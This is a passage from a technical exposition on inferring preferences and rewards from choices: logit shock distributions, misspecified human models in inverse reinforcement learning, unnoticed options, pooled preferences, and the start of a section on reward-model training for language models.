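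An action may also be missing from the records for reasons unrelated to its value. If an owner never knew she could scrap her machine, we cannot infer anything about what scrapping is worth to her from the fact that she kept it. Gandhi and colleagues mention models in which some products go unsold because no shopper considers them, and other models in which tastes vary too little for anyone to want them. They advise trying several methods when the reason is unclear.

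Close choices provide more informative evidence. A dealer could raise his offer for new machines until half the owners accept, and that price would show how much better keeping a machine was than scrapping it without payment. This works for scrapping because owners can reasonably be tempted to do it. The same experiment with missing safety guards or fires would be unethical, so an observer who needs to know how bad those are has to rely on other evidence, such as accident costs or direct questions about the outcomes.

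## How much depends on the assumed distribution of the shocks?

When owners keep 98% of their new machines, the logit model implies that keeping is worth 3.89 more than scrapping. The 98% comes from the records, but the 3.89 also depends on the assumption that the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution. Assuming another distribution would give a different value for the same 98%.

### One frequency, four answers

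In a choice between two options, only the difference between their shocks matters. That difference is logistic for Gumbel shocks and normal for Thurstone's normal shocks. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) also studies exponential shocks, whose difference follows the Laplace distribution. The Laplace has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the logistic. The Cauchy distribution's tails are heavier still, so heavy that it has no mean.

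The next table shows the value gap that each distribution implies. Gaps are scaled so that a 75% choice probability means a gap of 1 under every distribution.

| Choice probability | Normal | Logistic | Laplace | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| 99.9% | 4.6 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 318 |

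People choose the worse option only when the difference in shocks favors it by more than the value gap. Large shocks are rare under a normal distribution, so a gap of 3.4 is enough for people to choose the better option 99% of the time. Large shocks are much more common under a Cauchy distribution, so the same choice probability requires a gap of 31.8.

The assumed distribution doesn't affect which option we infer is better. All four distributions are symmetric around zero, so the option people choose more than half the time has the higher value. A more lopsided split also means a larger gap in value, as long as the shocks have the same distribution in each choice being compared.

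The size of the gap matters when weighing one person's preference against another's. Suppose a town can afford only one of two services. One resident would choose the library 99% of the time, and four others would each choose the swimming pool 75% of the time. If everyone's shocks are equally large, the town can add up the gaps, counting each pool supporter's gap as 1. The pool's supporters then have a total of 4, and the library's supporter has 3.4 with normal shocks or 4.2 with logistic shocks. The town would therefore build the pool if it assumed normal shocks and the library if it assumed logistic ones, even though nobody observed the shocks.

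### The machine with different shocks

In the dynamic problem, the distribution matters twice, because it also determines the value of being able to choose next year. If scrapping is worth 0, the value of a state is the average of whichever is larger, 0 or Q + ε, where Q is the value of keeping and ε is the shock to keeping minus the shock to scrapping. In the logit model this average equals −ln π(scrap|s). With normal shocks it is

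V = pQ + τφ(Q/τ)

where p is the probability of keeping, τ is the standard deviation of ε and φ is the standard normal density. Setting τ to 1.63 makes a 75% choice mean a gap of 1.10, as in the logit model.

For a new machine, which owners keep 98% of the time, Q is then 3.35 and V is 3.36. For an old one, which they keep 60% of the time, Q is 0.41 and V is 0.88. Subtracting the discounted future value from Q gives the rewards, as before. The last two columns of the next table give predictions of how many new machines owners will scrap, the first if every new machine becomes old within a year, and the second if the government instead offers a bounty of 3 for scrapping a new machine this year only.

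| Difference in shocks | Value of keeping new | Reward for keeping new | Reward for keeping old | Scrapped with faster wear | Scrapped with a bounty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.35 | 1.44 | −0.38 | 8.6% | 42% |
| Logistic | 3.89 | 1.72 | −0.42 | 7.3% | 29% |
| Laplace | 5.10 | 2.35 | −0.54 | 6.5% | 13% |

The reward for keeping a new machine is over 60% higher with Laplace shocks than with normal ones, but the forecasts for faster wear are fairly close. Laplace shocks imply a larger gap between keeping and scrapping, but also that the owner loses more from faster wear, and the two effects mostly offset. The forecasts for a bounty range from 13% to 42%, because the bounty is the same amount under every distribution and so nothing offsets the difference in the gap.

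The table excludes the Cauchy distribution because it would make the value of a state infinite. Its shocks can be so large that the average benefit of waiting to see next year's shocks is infinite.

### When data can test the assumption

We can't tell from the records of new and old machines which row is right, because every row reproduces the two scrapping rates exactly. To test which is right, we would need data on choices that the model links together.

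Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. Each gap in value is 1 unit, so the gap between A and C is 2 units. The predicted rate at which people choose A over C depends on the distribution. The last column shows roughly how many comparisons of A with C a researcher would need for an 80% chance of telling that distribution from the logistic at the 5% significance level.

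| Difference in shocks | A beats C | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.1% | 5,300 |
| Logistic | 90.0% | – |
| Laplace | 87.5% | 1,200 |
| Cauchy | 85.2% | 350 |

These figures assume that the researcher knows the two 75% rates exactly. If she has to estimate them as well, she needs more than 10,000 comparisons of each pair to tell normal from logistic shocks. She needs fewer when the options differ more in value. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, A should beat C 98.8% of the time with logistic shocks and 99.5% with normal ones, and about 1,500 comparisons of each pair are enough to tell them apart.

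The test also assumes that judges are equally noisy about every pair. If the shocks are logistic but 6% smaller for A against C than for the other two pairs, A beats C 91.1% of the time, the same rate as under the normal distribution.

With four options, a researcher can check whether any single link function fits. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and C beats D 70% of the time. If the same link function applies to every pair, the gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D:

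v(A) − v(B) > v(C) − v(D)

Adding v(B) − v(C) to both sides gives

v(A) − v(C) > v(B) − v(D)

so A must beat C more often than B beats D. If it doesn't, and there is enough data to rule out chance, no distribution of shocks can rescue the model. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because many different link functions would pass it.

A researcher who can change the gap by known amounts can learn much more. If the government offered randomly chosen owners bounties ranging from very small to very large, the share accepting each one would trace out the distribution of the shocks directly. But the bounties would have to be large enough to persuade nearly everyone, or the researcher would still have to guess the shape of the far tail.

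### Occasional mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button or answer without reading the question. Suppose 2% of choices are coin flips and the rest follow the logit model. Even if one option is overwhelmingly better, people will pick the other one in half of the coin flips, or 1% of all choices. No choice probability can then exceed 99%, so an observer who ignores the mistakes will never infer a value gap above ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

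| True gap | Observed choice probability | Gap inferred by the logit model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.3% | 1.93 |
| 4 | 97.2% | 3.56 |
| 6 | 98.8% | 4.38 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 4.59 |

Estimates of small value gaps are nearly right, but a gap of 10 looks almost the same as a gap of 6. More data won't help, because the observed choice frequency levels off at 99%. A coin flip acts like a shock too large for any value gap to overcome, so even a low rate of mistakes gives the noise a heavier tail than the Cauchy distribution.

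An observer who knows the mistake rate can correct for it. If a fraction m of choices are coin flips and people choose an option with overall probability p, the odds among deliberate choices are

(p − m/2) / (1 − p − m/2)

The answer is very sensitive to m, the share of decisions that are coin flips, when one option is rarely chosen. Owners scrap 2% of new machines, which gives a gap of 3.89 if none of the scrappings were mistakes. The gap rises to 4.57 if 2% of decisions are coin flips and to 5.26 if 3% are. At 4%, coin flips would account for every recorded scrapping, and the gap could be infinite.

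Mistakes also make it harder to test which distribution is right. In the example with 90% choices, the normal and logistic predictions for A against C differ by only 0.7 percentage points, and a mistake rate of 1% to 2% moves a frequency near 99% by about that much.

These calculations treat mistakes as unrelated to the options. Systematic biases, which push people towards a particular kind of option, can also change the inferred order.

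### Shocks that are related or unequal

The standard logit model assumes that the shocks to different options are independent. Suppose the commuter can choose between two bus lines and a train. Heavy traffic makes both buses worse, so it affects her choice between bus and train but not between the two buses. The choice between the buses is therefore less noisy, so even a small difference in their values will produce a lopsided split.

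For example, suppose each option's shock is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the two buses' shocks have a correlation of 0.9, and the train's shock is independent of both. If one bus is better than the other by 0.2, she will choose it over the other 67% of the time. If it is also better than the train by 0.2, she will choose it over the train only 56% of the time. An observer who assumes that all the shocks are independent will think the gap in value between the buses is about three times the gap between the better bus and the train.

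Unequal noise can reverse an inferred ranking. Suppose judges compare essays A and B with a reference essay, R, but never with each other. They prefer A to R 75% of the time and B to R 70% of the time, so a logit model ranks A above B, with gaps of 1.10 and 0.85 over R. But A and R are on the same topic, which makes them easier to compare, and the noise in that comparison is half as large as in the comparison of B with R. The true gap between A and R is then 0.55, which is smaller than the 0.85 gap between B and R, so B is the better essay. Comparing A directly with B would reveal the error, as long as the noise is symmetric. The risk is greatest when a model ranks many items that nobody has compared directly.

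In the machine example, shocks that differ in size between states cause a similar problem. Suppose the shocks are twice as large for old machines as for new ones, perhaps because repair bills for old machines vary more. The same scrapping rates then imply that keeping an old machine loses the owner 0.84 a year instead of 0.42. The reward for keeping a new machine also falls, from 1.72 to 1.31, because being able to choose whether to keep or scrap an old machine next year is worth more when the shocks are larger.

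### More iterations do not repair the model

Better estimation can't fix a wrong distribution, but some methods might be less sensitive to it than others. Bugni and Ura (2018), in *Inference in dynamic discrete choice problems under local misspecification*, studied this possibility for the iterated estimators that Aguirregabiria and Mira introduced. These estimators feed the model's predicted choices back in and estimate again.

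Bugni and Ura assume that the model is slightly wrong and that its error shrinks as the sample grows. They don't mean this literally, but it makes the mathematics tractable and approximates a real sample in which the model's error is small. If the model's error stayed fixed while the sampling error shrank to zero, different methods would generally converge to different wrong answers and would be hard to compare.

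Bugni and Ura prove that in large samples the estimate has the same bias and variance however many iterations are run, even though each one imposes the wrong model more strictly. Because of the flat top in the owner's problem, a small change in her assumed future behaviour has no first-order effect on the choices the model predicts today. This follows from the model's equations, so it holds whether or not the model is true.

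Bugni and Ura therefore recommend stopping after one round, because further rounds take computing time and gain nothing. They also studied estimators that weight the choice probabilities, but couldn't recommend a particular set of weights because the best weights depend on the size of the bias, which the researcher doesn't know.

The result covers only small errors and large samples, so it doesn't contradict the earlier warning that iterating with a wrong model can do harm. It does mean that agreement between two rounds of estimation is no evidence that the model is right.

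### How far can a prediction move?

Another approach is to accept that the distribution is unknown and calculate the range of possible answers. Andriy Norets and Xun Tang did this in 2014 for dynamic choices between two actions. For each candidate set of rewards and prediction, their method uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether any distribution of shocks could produce both the prediction and the observed choices. The candidates that pass make up the range of possible answers.

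Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, developed a method for measuring how much a prediction changes if the assumed distribution is slightly wrong. It also covers more than two actions and predictions about welfare. They start with a commonly assumed distribution, such as the Gumbel, and consider every distribution within a statistical distance δ of it. For each one, they adjust the rewards so that the model still fits the observed choices, then calculate the prediction. The smallest and largest predictions are the bounds. As δ grows, the bounds approach those that hold with no assumption about the distribution's shape.

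An earlier version of the paper, *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2021), applies this to Rust's data on bus engines to calculate how much average welfare (the bus operator's expected discounted payoff) would rise if maintenance costs fell by 10%. With Gumbel shocks, the increase is about 73. The other distributions must have the same mean and variance as the Gumbel.

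| Distance from Gumbel, δ | Welfare gain | Replacement cost | Maintenance cost parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 73 | 10.2 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 | 44.6 to 105.4 | 7.3 to 13.4 | 1.40 to 3.31 |
| 1 | near 0 to 160.5 | 3.2 to 17.2 | 0.09 to 5.04 |

A distance of 0.01 is small. On a graph, the distributions that produce the bounds of 44.6 and 105.4 are very hard to tell from the Gumbel distribution. Using Gumbel shocks with the cost estimates from either bound would change the predicted choice probabilities by at most 1.4 percentage points. Yet the upper bound on the welfare gain is more than twice the lower bound.

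The costs explain most of this. Low maintenance and replacement costs can fit the observed replacements about as well as high ones if the assumed distribution of the shocks is adjusted slightly. But a 10% cut in a low cost is worth much less than a 10% cut in a high one.

At a distance of 1, some of the distributions are less plausible. The upper bound requires a correlation of 0.62 between the shock to replacing the engine and the shock to keeping it, with the difference between the two shocks bunched near zero. The distributions behind the lower bound are less distorted. A researcher who finds the bunching implausible could rule it out by requiring a smoother shape, but Christensen and Connault point out that the narrower bounds would then come from this requirement rather than from the economic model.

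Their second example shows that even the sign of a result can depend on the distribution. In 2017, Pierre-André Chiappori, Bernard Salanié and Yoram Weiss used a model of the American marriage market to estimate how much a college degree improved women's marriage prospects. For white women, their estimate of the advantage of a degree over some college was negative for those born in the early 1940s and positive for those born in the late 1960s. If the distribution of the shocks is allowed to differ from Gumbel by a distance of only 0.01, the bounds include zero for every birth year, so we can no longer conclude from the model that the sign changed.

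The bounds were narrow when Christensen and Connault held women's estimated preferences fixed and changed only the distribution used to calculate the advantage, but wide when they re-estimated the preferences under each distribution. So most of the sensitivity came from inverting the choice probabilities to recover preferences, not from calculating the advantage. Adding a symmetry restriction on the shocks to different types of husband cut the width of the bounds by about two-thirds. With that restriction, the data again supported a rise in the advantage at a distance of 0.01.

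The first version of *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2019) used the simulated firm from Kalouptsidi and colleagues' work. When demand is high, the firm enters the market 93.6% of the time. With Gumbel shocks, the model predicts that a subsidy of 0.9 will raise this to 95.0%. When other shock distributions are allowed, the bounds on the prediction run from 93.6% to 100%.

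The predicted effect of the subsidy on entry looked safe when only the anchor was unknown, because the distribution of the shocks stayed the same. If the distribution is unknown too, the choices don't show how often a firm that stays out is close to entering. The subsidy might lead the firm to enter every time it would otherwise have stayed out, or never. The economic model implies only that the subsidy won't reduce entry.

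Christensen and Connault are sceptical of Bugni and Ura's approach of studying only very small errors. The usual justification for it is that tests would detect a large error as data accumulated. In the models Christensen and Connault study, no amount of data on choices reveals the full distribution of the shocks, so a large error could go undetected indefinitely. Their objection seems right for the distribution of the shocks, although some other errors in a model are easier to detect. But their bounds describe the worst case and don't show how likely the true answer is to be near either end.

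### When the distribution hardly matters

For choice probabilities between about 10% and 90%, the normal and logistic distributions imply value gaps that differ by 5% or less when they are scaled to give the same gap at 75%. If all the observed frequencies are in this range and come from a few hundred observations, the sampling error will usually be larger than that difference.

For example, Mikkola and colleagues used simulations to test a method for recovering a person's beliefs, such as which settings of a machine-learning program are likely to work well, from choices between pairs of possibilities. The value of each possibility is the logarithm of the probability density that the person assigns to it. The method assumed Gumbel shocks of a fixed size, but some of the simulated people had exponential or normal shocks. The table shows the average distance between the recovered and true beliefs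 for three test patterns when the scale parameter of the shocks matched the assumed value.

| True shocks | One crescent | Two crescents | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (as assumed) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Exponential | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Normal | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Assuming the correct distribution gave the best result for only one pattern, and the differences were mostly no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The size of the shocks mattered more in some cases. With Gumbel shocks more than six times as large as the method assumed, the error for the single crescent rose from 0.37 to 0.60. Mikkola and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly robust to assuming the wrong type or size of shock, though they note that recovering the beliefs exactly would require knowing both. Each simulation used about 2,000 comparisons to recover a two-dimensional pattern, so other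 errors probably hid much of the effect of assuming the wrong distribution.

Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, found that the effect of the assumed distribution depends on which quantity the researcher wants to estimate. They simulated contests between about 100 items, with one contest per pair. The results depended on each item's merit and on measured circumstances, such as playing at home. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model that assumed standard logistic noise. The table shows the largest bias among the estimates they report for merits and the effects of circumstances.

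| True noise | Bias in merits | Bias in effects of circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic (as assumed) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Normal | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| Logistic, but less spread out | 0.21 | 0.001 |
| Lopsided, with two peaks | 0.22 | 0.001 |

The estimated effects of circumstances, whose true size was 0.5, hardly changed. The estimated merits were much less reliable, and noise of the right type but the wrong size distorted them about as much as noise of the wrong type. Song and colleagues suggest that the effects of circumstances remained reliable because every contest provides information about them, while only about 100 contests involve any one item. That explains why these estimates are precise, but more data doesn't normally remove a bias caused by the wrong model, so it is unclear how far the result would apply to other settings.

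Their own method doesn't assume a distribution, but it needs one measured circumstance that varies continuously and shifts the contest by a known amount per unit, like the bounties of different sizes for the machines. The circumstance has to vary widely enough to outweigh any difference in merit plus any noise. In the three cases where the noise wasn't standard logistic, this method reduced the largest bias in the merits from around 0.2 to less than 0.02. When the noise was standard logistic, its largest bias was 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the Bradley–Terry model.

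## If people do not choose as the model says, how wrong can the reward be?

The model can be wrong about more than the shocks. Every calculation so far has also assumed that the workshop owner discounts the future at a known rate, understands how machines age and considers scrapping hers every year. If any of these assumptions is false, the same scrapping rates (2% for new machines and 40% for old ones) imply different rewards.

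| What is true of the owner | Reward for keeping new | Reward for keeping old | Keeping a new machine for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| She behaves as the model assumes | 1.72 | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| Her discount factor is 0.5, not 0.9 | 2.68 | −0.05 | 4.45 |
| She believes that new machines never age | 0.37 | −0.42 | −2.76 |
| She considers scrapping in only half of all years | 2.00 | −0.86 | −3.42 |

The last column leaves out shocks and uses the machines' real rate of ageing, with a discount factor of 0.9. Scrapping a machine immediately is worth 0.

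A short-sighted owner gives little weight to next year, so a new machine must earn her more this year to explain why she keeps it so often. An owner who thinks new machines stay new will keep even one that earns very little. The forgetful owner in the last row scraps 80% of old machines when she thinks of it, so she dislikes them much more than her overall scrapping rate of 40% suggests.

All four rows fit the records exactly. An observer who assumes the first row when the second is true will advise the owner to scrap a new machine that is worth 4.45 to keep. That figure is right only if her impatience is a mistake. If she really does care that little about next year, 0.9 is the wrong discount factor for judging her welfare, and an observer can't tell from her choices which is the case.

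### What happens in simulations

These errors are hard to measure in real people because nobody knows their true rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated choosers with known rewards and gave each a bias by altering one part of the equation for value. Some choosers had a low discount factor, for example, while others overestimated their control over random events or gave extra weight to losses. The observer had to work out which of 64 possible rewards a chooser had.

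When the observer treated biased choosers as unbiased people who make random mistakes, the results could be worse than ignoring the data, because the observer became confident in the wrong reward. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming no bias. Even modeling short-sightedness in the wrong form helped, such as assuming a low discount factor for someone who actually plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

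Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the observer knows about the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching these short-sighted drivers removed about half of the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward.

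### Two theorems about small errors

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a nearly correct model of people guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. It describes the reward by a list of parameters, θ, and measures the error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

They measure the error in the model of behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability), with each action weighted by how often people really take it. If an owner scraps 2% of new machines and the model predicts 1%, the divergence is

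0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.004

The paper's first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, the model can be as close to the truth as we like and still give a terrible reward. For any dataset and any assumed model, we can choose any divergence, however small, and some true pattern of behaviour within that divergence of the model will produce a large error. The squared error in the inferred reward will be more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards.

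For example, suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1. Those with θ near 0 prefer low numbers and those with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The only recorded choice is 1, so the observer infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 are also drawn to a tiny interval that includes 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they hardly ever pick a number in it, and their overall behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts. But their probability density within the interval is far higher than anyone else's. An observer who knew about this attraction would conclude from the same record that θ is near 0.

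The proof puts a narrow peak like this around every recorded action, for a true reward far from the inferred one. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial. It also needs a strange dataset, in which every recorded choice falls inside intervals where people rarely choose. I expect this to be a poor guide to ordinary data, where the peaks would have to fall on the recorded actions by coincidence.

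The second theorem is more encouraging. It requires the logarithm of each choice probability to be *strongly concave* in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average covers the states that people actually visit. The main idea of the proof is short if there is enough data to ignore sampling error. Score each candidate reward by the average log-probability that the model gives to the recorded actions. No reward can score higher than the true probabilities would, and the true reward falls short of that maximum by exactly the divergence. The inferred reward has the best score of all the candidates, so it beats the true reward by at most the divergence. But strong concavity means that a reward at distance x from the best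 one scores at least (c/2)x² lower. The squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence. (The published proof has a slip in one step, where it averages over actions as if people had the inferred reward, but this argument avoids it.)

The bound's usefulness depends on c. For a single logit choice whose only parameter is the value gap, the curvature is p(1−p), which shrinks quickly as the gap grows.

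| Largest value gap considered possible | Multiplier, 2/c |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 300 |
| 10 | 44,000 |

This is why a divergence of only 0.004 between scrapping rates of 1% and 2% can correspond to an error of 0.70 in the value gap. If the gap has no limit, no positive c works, so the theorem doesn't apply even to the ordinary logit model.

Strong concavity also rules out cases where two very different rewards explain the same action. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best action if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who sees a person move up can't tell whether the reward is low or high, and a small error in the model could shift the estimate from one to the other. The condition also excludes reward shaping, because shaping leaves behaviour the same.

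### Tests with simulated and real players

Hong and colleagues tested whether small errors in the model cause large errors in the reward in practice. In their first experiments, a simulated player moved around a grid containing lava, a goal of unknown value, and a nearer but smaller prize. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some players underestimated this risk and headed for the goal when the nearer prize was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer prize too often. In all three layouts, when the divergence was small, the error in the inferred value of the goal was also small.

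The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the actions of a player who misjudged the engines or was still learning.

Finally, they collected games from ten people and trained a network to imitate their combined play. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues then tried a series of models that mixed near-perfect play with the imitated human play. As the human share rose, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell.

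The error had to disappear once the model matched the players exactly, so the useful finding is that it didn't jump as the model got closer to them. But larger problems become difficult when different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and each experiment had only one unknown parameter, which left little room for that. The ten people also all had the same goal, so pooling their games could not show what happens when people want different things.

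### A slightly wrong discount factor

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they ask a different question, which is whether the inferred reward ranks policies in the same order as the true one.

The distance between reward parameters doesn't measure how wrong a reward is. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for keeping a machine are very close but make opposite actions optimal, while rewards of 1 and 100 make the same action optimal.

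Skalse and Abate's first paper on the subject, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), requires the inferred reward to be exactly right in this sense. A model that assumes people always act optimally then tolerates no misspecification, but softmax models tolerate some. In one version, people choose by the softmax but plan as if they will act perfectly from the next step on. An observer who uses this version will still identify the best actions as long as people choose them most often and sometimes choose each of the others. The observer will get the whole ranking of policies right only if people follow the assumed softmax rule exactly, except that the scale of the randomness can be wrong. The maximum-entropy model, which has the same equations as our dynamic logit model, also allows only this exception.

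That left open what happens when the model is only slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are close to the truth, the ranking of policies is not guaranteed to be. The 2023 paper had suggested that it presumably would be.

A new measure of the distance between rewards first removes differences in shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If either the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the recovered reward and the true one in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

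Suppose an owner's true discount factor is 0.91, the observer assumes 0.90, and her rewards change so that one action gives 90 more this year and 100 less next year. The two changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.90, but at 0.91 they make the action worth 1 less. Scaling up both changes increases this loss and can reverse her ranking of policies, even though the original and changed rewards are equivalent under the observer's model.

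Transition probabilities cause the same problem if the reward depends on what happens after the action. Suppose keeping a new machine pays an extra 100 if it is still new next year and costs an extra 100 if it isn't. If the machine has a 50% chance of staying new, these amounts cancel on average. If the chance is really 51%, they add an average of 2 to the reward for keeping it.

Both examples need large payments that almost cancel, and this helps to reconcile the two lines of work. Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that only one reward fits the data best. They prove that an error in the discount factor changes behaviour by a divergence of at most

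2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in β) / ((1 − β)(1 − β′))

where β and β′ are the true and assumed discount factors. As the largest possible reward grows, so does the bound. Skalse and Abate put no limit on rewards in their main results, and don't assume that a single reward fits best.

In the keep-or-scrap example, assuming that scrapping is worth 0 rules out the troublesome payments. If the observer then uses a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.90, the inferred reward for keeping a new machine rises by only 0.02. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the true reward must satisfy the restriction. Hong and colleagues' bound holds here but is very loose, allowing a divergence of 6.3 when the actual divergence is below 0.0001.

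Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour itself, whatever their cause. They prove that for any model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. This is less serious than it sounds, because the reversed preference can be tiny, as when someone keeps a machine 50.1% of the time and the observer records 49.9%. Their measure removes differences in scale, so reversing a trivial preference counts as much as reversing an important one. In their longer paper later in 2024, Skalse and Abate note that the basic proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't fully solve this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

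Neither side has shown how large the errors usually are for real people. Skalse and Abate show that accuracy can't be guaranteed without further assumptions, while Hong and colleagues show that some assumptions are enough. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume strong concavity but hardly examine when it holds. The table of multipliers above suggests this criticism is fair, at least where people have strong preferences.

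### Options that people do not notice

A person's choice also depends on which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. An observer who assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

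Overlooking an option can reverse the inferred preference even when most of the data come from people choosing sensibly. Suppose the cheaper pack's reward is higher by 2, so shoppers who notice both packs buy it 88% of the time. If only 30% notice it, its overall share is 26%, and the logit model implies its reward is lower by 1.02. The model ranks the packs in the wrong order whenever fewer than 57% of shoppers notice the cheaper one. More sales data won't help, but an experiment that draws shoppers' attention to the cheaper pack would.

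Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error on grids with patches of lava and measured how much reward a robot lost because of it. A simulated person demonstrated the best route she could think of. The robot inferred her reward from that route, but assumed she had chosen it from a different list of routes than the one she had considered.

| Did the person consider the best route? | How the robot's list differed from hers | Average loss | Largest loss |
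|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Each had routes that the other lacked | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | The robot's list had extra routes | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Each had routes that the other lacked | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The typical loss was zero in every row, because the robot often ended up with the same plan anyway. A few very bad cases account for the high average in the last row. In one example, the person considered only two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava. The robot concluded that she wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible, when she wanted the opposite.

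Some errors cancel on average. If the person would demonstrate the same route from either list, and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped, any loss from one arrangement is matched by a gain from the other. Real errors are unlikely to be this symmetrical, since observers probably overestimate what people notice more often than they underestimate it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a long list of options, which makes the worst case less likely. That seems sensible for avoiding complete reversals, but it would not have helped with the peanuts, where the mistake was to assume that the shopper had seen more than they had.

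### Several people treated as one

Even if each person follows the logit model exactly, their combined choices usually don't. This matters for reward models because developers often fit a single set of scores to comparisons from many people.

Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 6 units, and the other 60% prefer B by 2. The average preference is

0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

in favour of A. But the first group chooses A 99.8% of the time and the second group chooses it 11.9% of the time, so A's overall share is

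0.4 × 0.998 + 0.6 × 0.119 = 47%

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores B 0.12 higher than A. If everyone had preferred A by 1.2, A would have won 77% of the time.

The first group's strong preferences have little effect on the estimate because a choice probability can't go above 100%. If that group preferred A by 100 units instead of 6, the average preference for A would rise to 38.8, but A would still win only 47% of comparisons. Weak preferences cause much less error because the logit curve is nearly straight around 50%. If both groups' preferences were a tenth as strong, A would win 52.8% of the time and the inferred preference would be 0.114, close to the true average of 0.12. So more randomness in individual choices can make the average easier to recover.

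The inferred ranking can also depend on which pairs people compare, even when their preferences stay the same. Suppose the same people each value a third answer, C, exactly halfway between A and B. If they compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B, then A wins 54% of its comparisons and B wins 46%. The fitted model now scores A 0.34 higher than B.

Hong and colleagues noted in 2022 that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. In 2025 Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied this problem for language models, assuming that each person follows a separate Bradley–Terry model. They compared the best average value any language model could give people with the average they get from the trained one. For standard preference training, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially as individual choices become less random, and it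 has no limit for some ways of selecting the pairs people compare. This is because, as the two-group example shows, the frequencies of less random choices reveal less about how much each person cares.

Asking each person more than once can at least reveal that the group is divided. If people answer the A–B question twice, with fresh shocks each time, 41% will choose A both times. If everyone had the same slight preference for B, only 22% would. A developer who has just one answer from each person can't tell these two groups apart.

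But finding the groups doesn't settle how to weigh them. The average of 1.2 in favour of A assumes that everyone's shocks are equally large. Suppose instead that the people who prefer A have shocks a fifth the size of everyone else's. Their preference is worth only 1.2 in the other group's units, and the average favours B by 0.72, even though the choices are identical in both cases.

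## What happens when a reward model is trained on few comparisons?

In the example of answers A and B, we knew that A won 47% of its comparisons. Developers who train reward models rarely have such a percentage, because they usually show each pair of answers to only one person, once. The answer that person picks then has an observed win rate of 100%.

### How a reward model learns from single labels

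Training starts with a language model writing two answers to a prompt, such as a question about a medicine, and a person picking the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that developers ask for comparisons instead of scores because a rater may not know whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1, but can often tell which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

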